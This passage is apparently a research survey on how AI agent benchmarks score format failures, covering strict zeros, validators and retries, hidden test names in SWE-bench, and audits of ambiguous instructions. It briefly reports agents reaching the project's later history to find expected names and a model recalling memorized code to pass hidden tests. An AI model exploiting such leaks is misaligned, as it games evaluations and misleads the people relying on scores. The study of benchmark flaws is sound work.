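An accepted answer gets the same score in both modes, so each drop comes entirely from the runs that strict evaluation set to zero. This makes it possible to work out how good those runs were. Hunyuan lost 12.66 points, averaged over 86 tasks, because of 17 runs. Their average answer-based score was therefore

12.66 × 86 ÷ 17 = 64.0.

The same calculation gives the last two columns below for the other systems.

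| System | Runs set to zero | Known to have no submission | Average score of those runs | Average score of accepted runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5 Preview | 32 | 1 | 55.5 | 54.9 |
| Hunyuan 4 Preview | 17 | 17 | 64.0 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14 | 14 | 61.2 | 63.3 |
| Ling 3.0 Flash | 10 | 7 | 14.3 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 0 | 71.9 | 66.6 |

Ling is the exception. It failed twice as often as Opus 5.5 to get an answer accepted, but it lost less than half as many points because most of its unaccepted work would have earned few points. A small gap between the two scores therefore doesn't prove that a system submits reliably.

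Opus 5.5 lost some excellent work, since two of its five rejected answers must have scored about 99 and 95 out of 100. Its average on the 14 Evaluate & Decide tasks fell from 77.2 to 70.1, a loss of about 99 points in total. The same calculation gives losses of about 95 points in Research & Evidence, 48 in Forecast & Model and 117 in Integrated Research. Because a task is worth at most 100 points, the Integrated Research loss needs at least two rejected answers, which leaves exactly one for each of the other three categories.

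Some benchmarks handle invalid runs in a third way, by leaving them out of the average. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026), which tests agents on medical prediction tasks, reports one score that counts invalid runs as zero and another that covers only valid runs. The second score can make a system look better than it is if its invalid runs are on hard questions. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found that the model Gemma had the highest answer score of three models when only submitted answers counted, and the lowest when missing answers counted as zero. In *Investor's Last Exam*, leaving out invalid runs would raise Ling's score from 42.6 to 46.3. Grading the last available answer avoids this problem because every task stays in the average.

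### Never submitting and never passing

Hunyuan never called the submission tool on 16 of the 37 reports and one of the eight market forecasts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never called it on 14 reports. These missing calls account for all the zeros both systems received, so both had every structured analysis accepted and failed mainly on the reports, which have the simplest format.

The agents most likely wrote the report as an ordinary final message, as a chatbot would, and forgot the tool call. Trouble with formatting can't explain this pattern. Lack of persistence doesn't explain it well either, since the unsubmitted answers scored about 60 on average and the agents must have finished most of the work. Forgetting the call is a failure of tool use, or of following the instruction to use the tool. It matters if the report is meant for software that only accepts submissions through the tool, but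 a person reading the conversation would still have the report.

The scaffold can prevent some of these failures. According to UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, the documentation for a standard agent in Inspect, models sometimes mention calling the submission tool without calling it, which is "typically an oversight". Inspect then sends a message encouraging the model to continue or submit. Jiang and colleagues describe no such reminder. A reminder might have recovered many of Hunyuan's 17 runs, so Hunyuan's strict score partly reflects how the researchers ran the model.

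In other benchmarks, an agent that submits nothing has often given up or run out of time. *Zero2Repo* (2026), which asks agents to build whole software projects, reports 19 runs that ended without a submission and 28 that reached the two-hour limit. All of them scored zero, as did submissions that failed a single test out of hundreds. *Mingbird* (2026) describes a scaffold that prevents an agent from finishing if a required file is missing or a test fails. There were 40 runs in which it blocked the agent at least once. Only four runs with this scaffold ended with less than half credit, compared with 23 to 44 for each of the other scaffolds. The scaffolds differed in other ways, so the blocking may not explain the whole difference.

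Unlike Hunyuan, Opus 5.5 always called the tool, but on five tasks the tool rejected all three of its attempts. The model got the format wrong and then failed to recover from the errors. Jiang and colleagues do not list the errors behind those 15 rejections, so the model may have ignored clear error messages, or the messages may have been unhelpful.

Step 5 Preview probably had the same problem on a larger scale. Most of its other 31 zeros were probably rejected structured analyses, since a report needs only some text and is hard to reject. Some of the 31 could instead be missing submissions, because the published counts of those cover only reports and market forecasts.

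### Why three attempts may not be enough

*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) shows how a model can use up its attempts on the wrong error. Nine models answered questions in three stages, with a schema in the prompt at each stage. A program checked every reply, returned any errors and allowed three retries. Of 973 runs, 948 finished.

Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 24 of the 25 failed runs. It wrapped every first reply in code block markers, which produced an error about invalid JSON. In those 24 runs, the reply also had a field that was too long, but the checker couldn't report this until Haiku removed the markers. In 23 of them, Haiku first received the length error after its third attempt, so under a limit of three attempts it would have failed without seeing that error. Haiku was partly to blame, since the prompt stated the length limit from the start.

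The other failed run, by GPT-4o-mini, broke the only rule that the prompt didn't state. A validator can reveal such a rule before grading, but the agent then has to use up attempts discovering something the prompt should have included.

Part of the benefit of a validator comes from trying again. Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write programs to answer 30 questions from European Union statistics, with three runs per question. It got 51.1% exactly right with one attempt. With up to two retries after a crash or invalid output, the score rose to 76.7%, whether the model received the error message or only the original request again. The uncertainty is about 12 points either way, but the messages clearly weren't responsible for most of the gain.

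A second attempt works well for random slips, but it is less likely to help a model that consistently misreads a specification, as Opus 5 may have done with BixBench3's column names. A specific error message should matter more in that case. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) gives some support for this from text-based games. Agents given raw error output gained nothing from more than four model calls, but one of the two models kept improving up to six calls when the messages stated where the failure occurred, what the checker found and what it expected.

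### MLE-bench's separate checker

An earlier benchmark, *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), lets agents check their format without using up a submission. It uses 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. The agent trains a model and writes its predictions to a file named `submission.csv`, and the benchmark awards a bronze, silver or gold medal if the result would have earned one in the original competition.

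Kaggle often lets competitors submit up to five times a day and shows them a score each time. Chan and colleagues replaced this with a local server that agents could use without limit. The server ran the grader on the file and reported either that it was valid or what the error was, but never revealed the score. The prompt gave every agent the server's address and a script for using it.

The results separate missing files from invalid ones. The figures are percentages of attempts, and AIDE, OpenHands and MLAB are scaffolds.

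| Model and scaffold | No submission | Invalid submission | Valid submission | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, AIDE | 1.6 | 15.6 | 82.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o, AIDE | 29.3 | 15.8 | 54.9 | 8.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AIDE | 31.1 | 17.8 | 51.1 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, AIDE | 53.7 | 19.0 | 27.3 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o, OpenHands | 40.9 | 7.1 | 52.0 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o, MLAB | 34.4 | 21.3 | 44.3 | 0.8 |

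Agents often did not use the free checker, even though the prompt encouraged them to. OpenHands and MLAB also tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, despite having 24 hours.

Differences in how often agents submit valid files partly explain their medal rates. If GPT-4o with AIDE had submitted valid files as often as o1-preview, and the share of its valid files that won medals had stayed the same, its medal rate would have been about 13%, closing roughly half of the gap to o1-preview's 16.9%. Validity does not explain why GPT-4o won twice as many medals with AIDE as with OpenHands, since it submitted valid files about equally often with both. Unlike *Investor's Last Exam*, MLE-bench has no content score, because a grader can't assess predictions that the agent never wrote.

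The best agents no longer have this problem. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports valid submissions on all 75 tasks and medals on 76.0%, and two of the rival systems it lists also reached 100% validity. But validity can still decide comparisons between weaker agents. *MLE-World* (2026) tested plain AIDE against an agent called Fusion on some of the same competitions. AIDE won gold twice as often, but Fusion ranked 10.4 percentile points higher on average against human competitors. Fusion submitted valid files in 96.1% of runs and AIDE in 78.4%. Among valid files alone, the published figures imply average percentiles of about 49 for Fusion and 47 for AIDE, so most of Fusion's advantage came from submitting valid files more often.

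### What a validator makes fairer, and what it can reveal

A strict zero is easier to defend when the agent has seen the exact fault and had a chance to correct it. Opus 5.5 received two warnings on each failed task before its last attempt. It also helps when the validator is part of the benchmark and available to every agent, as in *Investor's Last Exam* and MLE-bench. CORE-Bench's validator belonged to one scaffold.

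A validator gives this protection only if it checks every format rule that the grader applies. In Necula's first experiment, the grader required each entry in a ranking to use the key `code`, and units to appear as names such as "million euro". The instructions stated neither rule. Answers with the key `geo` met every stated requirement, so they evidently passed the validator and then failed the grader. Once the instructions stated both rules, the score with retries rose from 53.3% to 76.7%. MLE-bench reduces this risk because its server uses the grader itself.

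With a validator, the strict score also measures the ability to correct a faulty answer. In Verma's experiment, 75.7% of first attempts at a stage passed, but 97.4% of runs eventually finished. The first figure is a better guide for someone whose software will not send errors back.

The main danger is that the validator reveals part of the answer. The Inspect agent can be set to allow several submissions, but it runs the task's scorer to decide whether to offer another, so the agent learns that its answer was wrong. On a question with five choices, an agent that guesses would pass 20% of the time with one attempt and 60% with three. UK AISI defends this setting as a model of work such as fixing a bug, where an engineer can run tests and try again. It is much less suitable for questions with few possible answers.

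A format check can reveal part of the answer. If a validator for WebArena's question about airports near Niagara Falls returned a message that it expected two items, an agent that had found one would know to look for another. Necula warns that more detailed messages could leak part of the target specification. A safe message repeats only what the task has already stated, such as a field name, a data type or the list of shares to rank. An agent gains nothing from repeated guessing if it receives only such messages, so there is little reason to limit the number of checks. In *Investor's Last Exam*, however, every check uses up one of the three submissions.

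## SWE-bench: tests that demand names the task never gave

Unlike *Investor's Last Exam*, SWE-bench, an influential benchmark for coding agents, does not give agents a list of required fields. An agent submits a change to a program, and the grader runs tests that the agent has never seen. These tests can call functions by name, compare the wording of messages and check file paths, so they amount to a hidden output specification.

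### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Each SWE-bench task comes from a real bug report or feature request, called an issue, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the issue's text and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, or change to the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the grader then runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second group already passes and should still pass, which checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The patch must pass every test in both groups.

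The first group of tests comes from the pull request, the set of changes that originally fixed the issue. Developers usually write a fix and its tests together, so the tests only have to work with that one fix. If the fix adds a function, the tests can call it directly. This works in the original project, but it causes problems when the same tests are used to grade a new fix by someone who hasn't seen them.

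In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026, progress on these tasks had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI therefore checked whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

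The audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts at each. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The counts below are calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which enforce particular details of the code and so reject many correct patches | 35.5% | 49 |
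| Wide tests, which check features that the issue does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| All faults | 59.4% | 82 |

The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited tasks that o3 often failed, and faulty tests are one reason for failing. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500, and the true share is higher if any of the 362 unaudited tasks are also faulty.

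Narrow and wide tests both enforce unstated requirements, but only narrow tests reject work that is already complete. In sympy-18199, a task with wide tests, the issue describes one bug in a mathematical function, but the original pull request fixed three, and the tests check all of them. Models often fixed the described bug and failed on the other two. Accepting different names would not help here, because the other two bugs still haven't been fixed.

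### The missing function `get_annotation`

The task pylint-4551 concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. Python programmers can mark the type of a value, as in `a: str = None`, but pyreverse ignored these marks. The person who reported the issue wanted the diagram to show something like `a : String`.

The original fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. One of the test files imports it:

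```
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

Suppose an agent puts the same logic in a function called `read_type_hint`, and the diagrams come out exactly as requested. When the grader loads the test file, importing `get_annotation` raises an error, so none of the tests in that file run. The agent fails the task because it didn't use a name it had no way of knowing.

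A model can still pass such a test if it memorized the original code during training. In django-14725, the tests need a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly require. While solving the task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2 of the web framework Django. OpenAI gives this as an example from 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had considered them almost impossible. A hidden name can therefore favor models that have seen the answer, even if they are no better at programming.

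### A recommendation that lasted five months

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended the public part of SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark it had begun using itself. It also described GDPval as a better but more expensive approach for future work. In GDPval, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole.

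OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated these under a researcher's supervision and found 200 broken tasks, while a separate review by software engineers found 249. OpenAI called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models, but did not name a replacement.

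The best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks, so if 30% are broken, they must have passed some of the broken ones. OpenAI's count of broken tasks includes some whose tests are too easy. On others, a model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

### Labels, log messages and a Rust interface

SWE-bench Pro was meant to prevent failures over names. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) recognised in *SWE-Bench Pro* that tests often reject valid solutions whose interface (the names, inputs and outputs through which other code uses a function) differs from the one the tests expect. They therefore added a list of requirements to each issue and, where needed, a description of the interface. In a task for the book catalogue Open Library, for example, the agent is told to create a function called `stage_from_google_books` in a particular file. If a test checks the exact wording of an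 error log, the requirements should include that wording.

In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) audited hard tasks from many benchmarks and found a SWE-bench Pro task whose tests check `data-testid` strings and the format of log messages, neither of which the instructions specify. A `data-testid` is a label that web developers attach to part of a page, such as a button, so that tests can find it. Visitors never see the label, so a page could look and work exactly as requested and still fail the tests.

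Written requirements can also contradict the tests. In one task, the agent has to format entries in a table of contents. The examples in its instructions have one space before the first vertical bar, but OpenAI found that the hidden tests require two, so an agent that copies the examples exactly will fail.

Shi and colleagues criticise a task from *CRUST-Bench* (2025) for a similar reason. The benchmark asks models to translate 100 C projects into Rust. Its developers wrote the Rust interfaces by hand, with 3,085 functions in total, and the tests call those functions. Rust code must state whether a function borrows data or takes ownership of it. If a test passes borrowed text to `count_words`, it will not compile with a version that takes ownership, even if that version counts the words correctly. According to Shi and colleagues, the grader therefore rejects correct and memory-safe translations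 that differ from the expected interface in these details.

This criticism is weaker if the agent can see the interface. *CRUST-Bench* states that the interfaces are there to steer models towards safe Rust, which suggests that models were meant to have them. In that case the requirement is strict but visible, and an agent that changes a given function has ignored the specification. The benchmark is still a narrow test of translation, because the model does not have to design the interface.

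### Which names could an engineer have found?

One reasonable defence of unstated requirements is that real projects have conventions, and a good engineer reads the surrounding code before choosing a name or writing an error message. Cognition, which sells coding agents, relies on this idea in its benchmark, FrontierCode. The company gives agents instructions about a third as long as SWE-bench Pro's and expects them to infer what a project's maintainers want (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*).

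One FrontierCode task shows why this can be fair. The agent has to create a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used it for the first line of a long warning and sent the other lines directly to the error stream. The output was correct, but the patch failed. If someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text, the warning would be split between two places. An engineer could foresee that problem without seeing the grading criteria.

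Agents do sometimes infer details the task doesn't state. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models to look for tests that require more than the task states. Both models flagged four tasks that human reviewers had considered fine, over details such as an exact error message or the order of a list. Nearly all leading agents passed these tasks anyway.

But the defence only covers details an agent can work out from the task or the existing code. In the cases below, those sources are either unhelpful or misleading. The last three cases come from Aggarwal and Hu.

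| Task | What the tests require | What an engineer would find |
|---|---|---|
| pylint-4551 | A function called `get_annotation` | No mention in the issue; the original fix introduced the name |
| django-14725 | A parameter called `edit_only` | No explicit mention in the issue; the parameter was new |
| django-16667 | The text "0-0-0" when someone enters an impossibly large date | Existing code that returns the submitted values for other invalid dates |
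| django-11790 | A maximum length stored as the number 255 | Existing code that stores it as the text "255", which produces the same web page |
| pylint-4661 | Data saved in the user's cache directory | An issue that names a different directory |

In the last three cases, following the project's conventions or the issue makes an agent more likely to fail. None of the 30 leading submissions passed pylint-4661. The claim that "a good engineer would have known" therefore needs checking case by case, though these chosen examples can't show how often conventions mislead an agent.

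Mohl and colleagues found more of these failures in agents' transcripts on SWE-bench Verified. Reasonable fixes failed because the agent had not guessed the name of a directory or which parts of the code to update. Some agents also gained access to the project's later history, where they could find the expected names along with the original fix.

Even when a naming convention exists, hidden tests are stricter than code review in a real project. A reviewer who disliked the name `read_type_hint` could ask for a different one, and the change would take a minute. In SWE-bench, the agent gets neither that feedback nor a second attempt.

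### How many failed patches were correct?

Aggarwal and Hu's two models flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro (35%). Neither model had access to the project's code, so some flags may concern details an engineer could have looked up. On Verified, the 30 leading submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. This gap alone doesn't prove the tests are unfair, because the flagged tasks may also be harder.

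Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests only where they required something the issue hadn't specified. Of 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests for the fix but had not broken anything else, 1,331 (61%) passed the loosened tests.

Looser tests also let some wrong patches through. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks then passed. Most of the patches that passed came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported problem but missed a closely related case. When the model was allowed to leave the control tests unchanged, it always did. The 61% figure is therefore good evidence that many correct patches fail, but it is an upper bound on how many.

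Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, manually reviewed all 500 Verified tasks and found far fewer problems with exact wording. They found a mismatch between the issue and the original fix in 68 tasks (13.6%), but only one of these was in their category for tests that require an exact value or message missing from the issue. In that task, astropy-13033, the issue is a request for an error that identifies the missing columns, but the test requires one particular sentence.

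The two studies partly measured different things. Most of Wang, Xu and He's categories concern fixes that were incomplete, covered several issues or depended on later discussion. But their count of one still seems too low, because it leaves out the "0-0-0" in django-16667, which is also an exact value that the issue never gives.

### Three repairs and their costs

The simplest repair is to state the interface. For pylint-4551, one or two sentences could give the name, location and inputs of `get_annotation`. Deng and colleagues tested the effect of such information by removing the requirements and interface from SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to tests that accept only a narrow set of solutions. But the requirements also explain how a feature should behave, so removing them makes the task itself harder,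 and the figures don't show how much of the drop came from missing names alone.

A detailed specification can also reveal too much of the solution. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, found that the requirements often included details of the original solution that the tests did not check. An agent that receives the name and location of every function no longer has to decide how to organise the code, which may be a large part of the work on a feature that spans several files.

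Another repair is to test what the program does instead of how its code is organised. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a task in which a command's help text omits an option. The test calls the function `usage()` and passes only if it returns the text. A model that was checking the tests wrote a fix that printed the right help text, as the issue required, but the fix scored zero because `usage()` didn't return the text. A fairer test would run the command and look for the option in its output.

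Behavioural tests are harder to write when the issue allows many answers. The looser version of pylint-4661 accepts any absolute path that includes the name pylint, except the old location and the top level of the user's home directory. It accepts the directory named in the issue, but also `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue suggests.

A grader can also adapt the tests to each solution. In a task from *UserSWE* (2026), the original test called a function named `estimate_battery_level_percentage`, but the agent had named its function `voltage_to_percent`. The rewritten test found the function by its inputs and kept every check on its results. For credit, the agent's code must pass the rewritten test, and the old code must still fail it. The second condition rules out a test that accepts anything, but a rewrite could still drop a legitimate requirement. Agents or graders requested at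 least one rewrite in 14.6% of runs, and the benchmark's review process granted 51.2% of the requests.

FrontierCode also uses a language model to adapt some of its tests to an agent's function names and error messages. Each task's author then tries to write a valid solution that differs from the original. If that solution fails, the grading is too rigid. This check should catch cases like `get_annotation` before any agent takes the test, but it takes a lot of time. According to Lu and colleagues, the maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours for all 150.

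### Top scores that are closer than the tests' errors

Errors in the tests matter most when scores are close. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu found in November 2026 that neighbouring agents in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified are typically 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points apart, or one or two tasks out of 500. The top ten spans only 3.6 points, and no two of its agents differ by a statistically significant amount.

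Dong and colleagues measured false positives. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches, and the share ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents. This variation matters because the ranking would change little if every agent lost the same share. After allowing for chance, they estimate that the share typically varies by about two percentage points between agents, which is several times the gap between neighbours in the ranking.

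Among the top 30 agents, 18 neighbouring pairs had different scores, and correcting these errors reversed the order of 8 of them. Removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many. The order of neighbours was therefore mostly noise even before the correction, and better tests alone would not reliably rank agents this close together.

Dong and colleagues had no data on false negatives for individual agents, so they could only simulate the effect. Aggarwal and Hu's regrading gives a rough idea of how many false negatives each agent has. If every patch that passed the looser tests counted as correct, each of the 30 leading submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or 6.6 to 12 percentage points. One of the agents tied for sixth place would move up to second, and the two tied for first would fall to third and fourth.

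## Audits of format failures across many benchmarks

Most of the benchmarks above attracted attention because something went wrong, so we can't tell from them how common format failures are in general. Four broader studies have looked for format problems in the logs of many agent runs. Their figures range from about 4% to 75%, but they count different things, and none of them measures how many runs failed only because of their format. It is also hard to tell whether a task's instructions were at fault, and two groups of people who labelled the same failed runs often disagreed about this.

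### The failure labels in the Harbor study

Shi and colleagues used the Harbor framework to run eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. They ran each model in both Terminus-2, a scaffold that works with any company's models, and a scaffold made by the model's developer, such as Claude Code. They then examined failed runs by three leading models on hard tasks from 45 of the benchmarks to find the causes.

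To build their list of failure types, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 read a sample of failures and describe the cause of each in one sentence, then grouped the descriptions into types. Two panels of three people labelled 182 failed runs using a set of 18 labels. The researchers adjusted the instructions for a model judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, over 14 rounds by comparing its labels with the panels' labels. The judge then labelled 6,028 runs. A run could receive more than one label.

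The label "wrong output schema" applies when an answer's content is at least partly correct but the grader rejects its format, shape, encoding or key names. Examples include writing 4.0 where the grader requires 4, leaving out a required key, and adding text around the answer. Correct content in the wrong place and outputs the agent never produced each have their own label.

Another label, "specification–verification mismatch", covers defensible work that fails because the grader enforces something the instruction doesn't state, but its definition excludes mismatches that are purely about formatting. If an agent has to guess a JSON key and guesses wrong, its run therefore belongs under "wrong output schema", along with runs in which the agent ignored a clearly stated key. Even an accurate count of "wrong output schema" runs would not show how many of these failures were the agent's fault.

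### How far people and the judge agreed

The first panel applied "wrong output schema" to 12 of the 182 runs and the second to 11. With so few labels, the panels would agree on most runs even if they chose at random, because both would usually leave the label off. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For this label, Shi and colleagues report a kappa of 0.583, which fits an overlap of seven runs. The panels would then have agreed on those seven and on 166 runs that neither labelled, which is 173 of 182, or 95.1%. Chance alone would give 88.2%, so

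kappa = (0.951 − 0.882) ÷ (1 − 0.882) ≈ 0.58.

The panels agreed on 95% of all runs, but on fewer than half of the 16 or so that either panel considered a format failure. Format failures made up about 4% of the sample if both panels had to agree, and about 9% if one was enough.

The panels agreed even less about "specification–verification mismatch". The first panel applied the label to 16 runs and the second to 34, and kappa was 0.320. Shi and colleagues think the second panel used it too freely on underspecified tasks. The panels agreed more on whether a format was wrong than on whether an instruction was inadequate.

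The model judge was much worse at recognising format failures. In the runs used for this comparison, it labelled six as format failures, while people labelled 15. The kappa was 0.25, which fits an overlap of only three runs, so the judge probably missed 12 of the 15. It was particularly likely to miss wrong key names.

Because of this poor agreement, Shi and colleagues combined the format-failure label with five others, including timeouts and unverified claims of success, and did not publish a separate rate of format failures for each model and scaffold. The table shows the percentage of failed runs with each label.

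| Model | Scaffold | Wrong factual answer | Algorithmic bug | No output produced | Others, including wrong schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 27.3 | 20.2 | 1.4 | 17.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | Terminus-2 | 26.6 | 18.8 | 4.9 | 18.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 26.4 | 22.5 | 4.1 | 17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminus-2 | 23.2 | 17.7 | 5.0 | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 25.0 | 17.7 | 6.9 | 16.7 |
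| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Terminus-2 | 24.5 | 15.3 | 7.3 | 17.9 |

Opus 4.6's 24.3% in Terminus-2 could reflect more format failures, more timeouts or something else in the combined group. The figures for missing outputs are more reliable, because the judge's agreement with people on that label had a kappa of 0.66. GPT-5.4 failed to produce an output more than three times as often in Terminus-2 as in Codex, which suggests that the scaffold affects whether an agent delivers its work.

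### Why reviewers rejected a third of the hardest tasks

The same researchers also checked whether the tasks themselves were sound, because they wanted to build Harbor-Index, a small benchmark whose tasks were hard for good reasons. They started with the 1,311 tasks that the three leading models had solved in at most six of 18 attempts. A model auditor reduced these to 307, human reviewers kept just over 110, and a senior panel chose 100. After further checks and repairs, 82 tasks remained. The other 18 either stayed broken or became too easy once repaired.

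Reviewers required every check in the tests to follow from the instruction or the environment. They also required the difficulty to come from the work itself, so a task failed review if agents had the right idea but lost credit over unstated details such as decimal precision, column order or JSON keys.

In the human review, which covered more than 30 benchmarks, Shi and colleagues rejected about a third of the hardest candidate tasks as broken. As in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, this share does not apply to all tasks, because tasks that agents rarely solve are more likely to be faulty. However, the model auditor had already removed about three-quarters of the hard tasks before the human review, and many of those may also have been broken.

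Format requirements caused some of the faults. In a SWE-bench Pro task, most agents passed 162 of 168 tests, but the other six required a dictionary format that the description did not mention. A question from AA-LCR, a benchmark about long documents, accepted "0.304" but rejected "30.4 percentage points". A programming exercise showed a matrix as lines of text, but its hidden tests expected arrays. In another coding task, 14 runs by five combinations of model and scaffold all failed 53 tests and passed one, because the tests imported a name and path that the instruction did not give.

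Other tasks were broken for reasons unrelated to format. Several AA-LCR reference answers were wrong, and in each case all 16 combinations of model and scaffold had independently reached the same alternative value. In four tasks from GAIA2, which tests assistants in a simulated environment, the grader waited for events that never happened, and one agent ran for 36 hours. The fault was in the code that adapts GAIA2 to Harbor, not in the agent or GAIA2 itself. Shi and colleagues do not break down the rejected third by cause, so the share due to format is unknown.

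### Scanning transcripts for unclear formats

Mohl and colleagues looked for unclear instructions rather than failed answers. In July 2026, they reported testing GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as scanners that read transcripts of agent runs. The scanners and human reviewers used the same scale to rate how ambiguous the answer format was.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The task states the format precisely |
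| 1 | Minor ambiguities might cause confusion |
| 2 | The format is unclear or missing, even if the grader is lenient |
| 3 | The ambiguity makes a correct answer fail |

Grades 2 and 3 count as violations. A violation therefore doesn't always cost the agent points.

These judgments can be fine, as in an example from CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications. The agent had to send a stolen file in the form `{'file_path': 'file_content'}`. Claude Opus 4.6 first used `file_path` as a literal key, then reread the instruction and replaced it with the file's actual path, which worked. The GPT-5.4 scanner graded the ambiguity 2, while the human reviewer graded it 1.

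The main test used 895 transcripts from CORE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified, CVE-Bench, KernelBench (writing code for graphics processors) and Tau2-bench (customer service). People reviewed 163 of them and confirmed clear violations, including the unstated number of digits in CORE-Bench and the unstated names in SWE-bench Verified.

The next table shows how well the scanners did. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that a scanner flags, specificity is the share of transcripts without a violation that it does not flag, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

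| Scanner | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.25 (0.13–0.51) | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.45 (0.27–0.70) | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| Flagged by either | 0.61 (0.40–0.89) | 0.87 | 0.30 |

GPT-5.4 had an estimated sensitivity of 0.25 after the results were weighted to represent all 895 transcripts. Its sensitivity in the reviewed sample was 0.70, as it flagged 14 of the 20 violations that reviewers confirmed. The weighted estimate is lower because the researchers deliberately oversampled flagged transcripts, since violations were rare. Each violation found in an unflagged transcript therefore represented many others in transcripts that nobody had checked. The intervals are wide because the estimates depend on so few confirmed violations.

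The figures for the two scanners combined imply that about 8% of transcripts had a violation. Out of 1,000 similar transcripts, about 80 would have one. Together, the scanners would flag 49 of those and miss 31, and would wrongly flag about 120 of the other 920. About three in ten flagged transcripts would have a real violation.

Even these figures may somewhat overstate how well the scanners perform. The human reviewers could see the scanners' output while grading the test transcripts, so it may have influenced the grades used to judge the scanners.

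### What a clean scan can certify

A scan that finds nothing can't prove that every task states its format clearly, but it can make a high rate of violations unlikely. Suppose a share p of transcripts has a violation and the scanner detects a share s of violations. Each transcript then has a probability of p × s of revealing one, so the probability that n transcripts reveal none is

(1 − p × s)ⁿ.

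To rule out a violation rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, the sample must be large enough that, if the rate were 5%, the probability of detecting no violations would be at most 0.05. A reader that catches every violation would need 59 transcripts. Mohl and colleagues planned for a scanner with a sensitivity of 0.5, which would need about 120. With the sensitivities they later measured, the two scanners together would need 97 transcripts, Sonnet 4.6 alone 132, and GPT-5.4 alone 239.

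The calculation assumes that people check every flag and find no real violation, and that the transcripts are independent. Ten runs of one task share the same instructions, so they provide much less evidence than runs of ten different tasks.

A rate just below 5% can still matter, because a benchmark of 500 tasks could then contain 24 unclear ones, while neighbouring agents near the top of SWE-bench Verified are only one or two tasks apart. The result also applies only to the models that produced the transcripts, since another agent might interpret an instruction in a way none of them did.

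Some faults never appear in a transcript. A scanner may not have the reference answer, and it can't detect a bug in the scoring code unless the bug leaves a trace in the run. Scanners are therefore more useful for choosing which tasks people should read than for certifying that a benchmark is sound.

### Broken instructions and conflicting ones

Agents also break format rules that the task states clearly. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used language models to search 1,634 transcripts from the benchmarks AssistantBench (questions that require web research), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench. In over 60% of the failed tasks on AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, the agent's final answer violated an explicit instruction.

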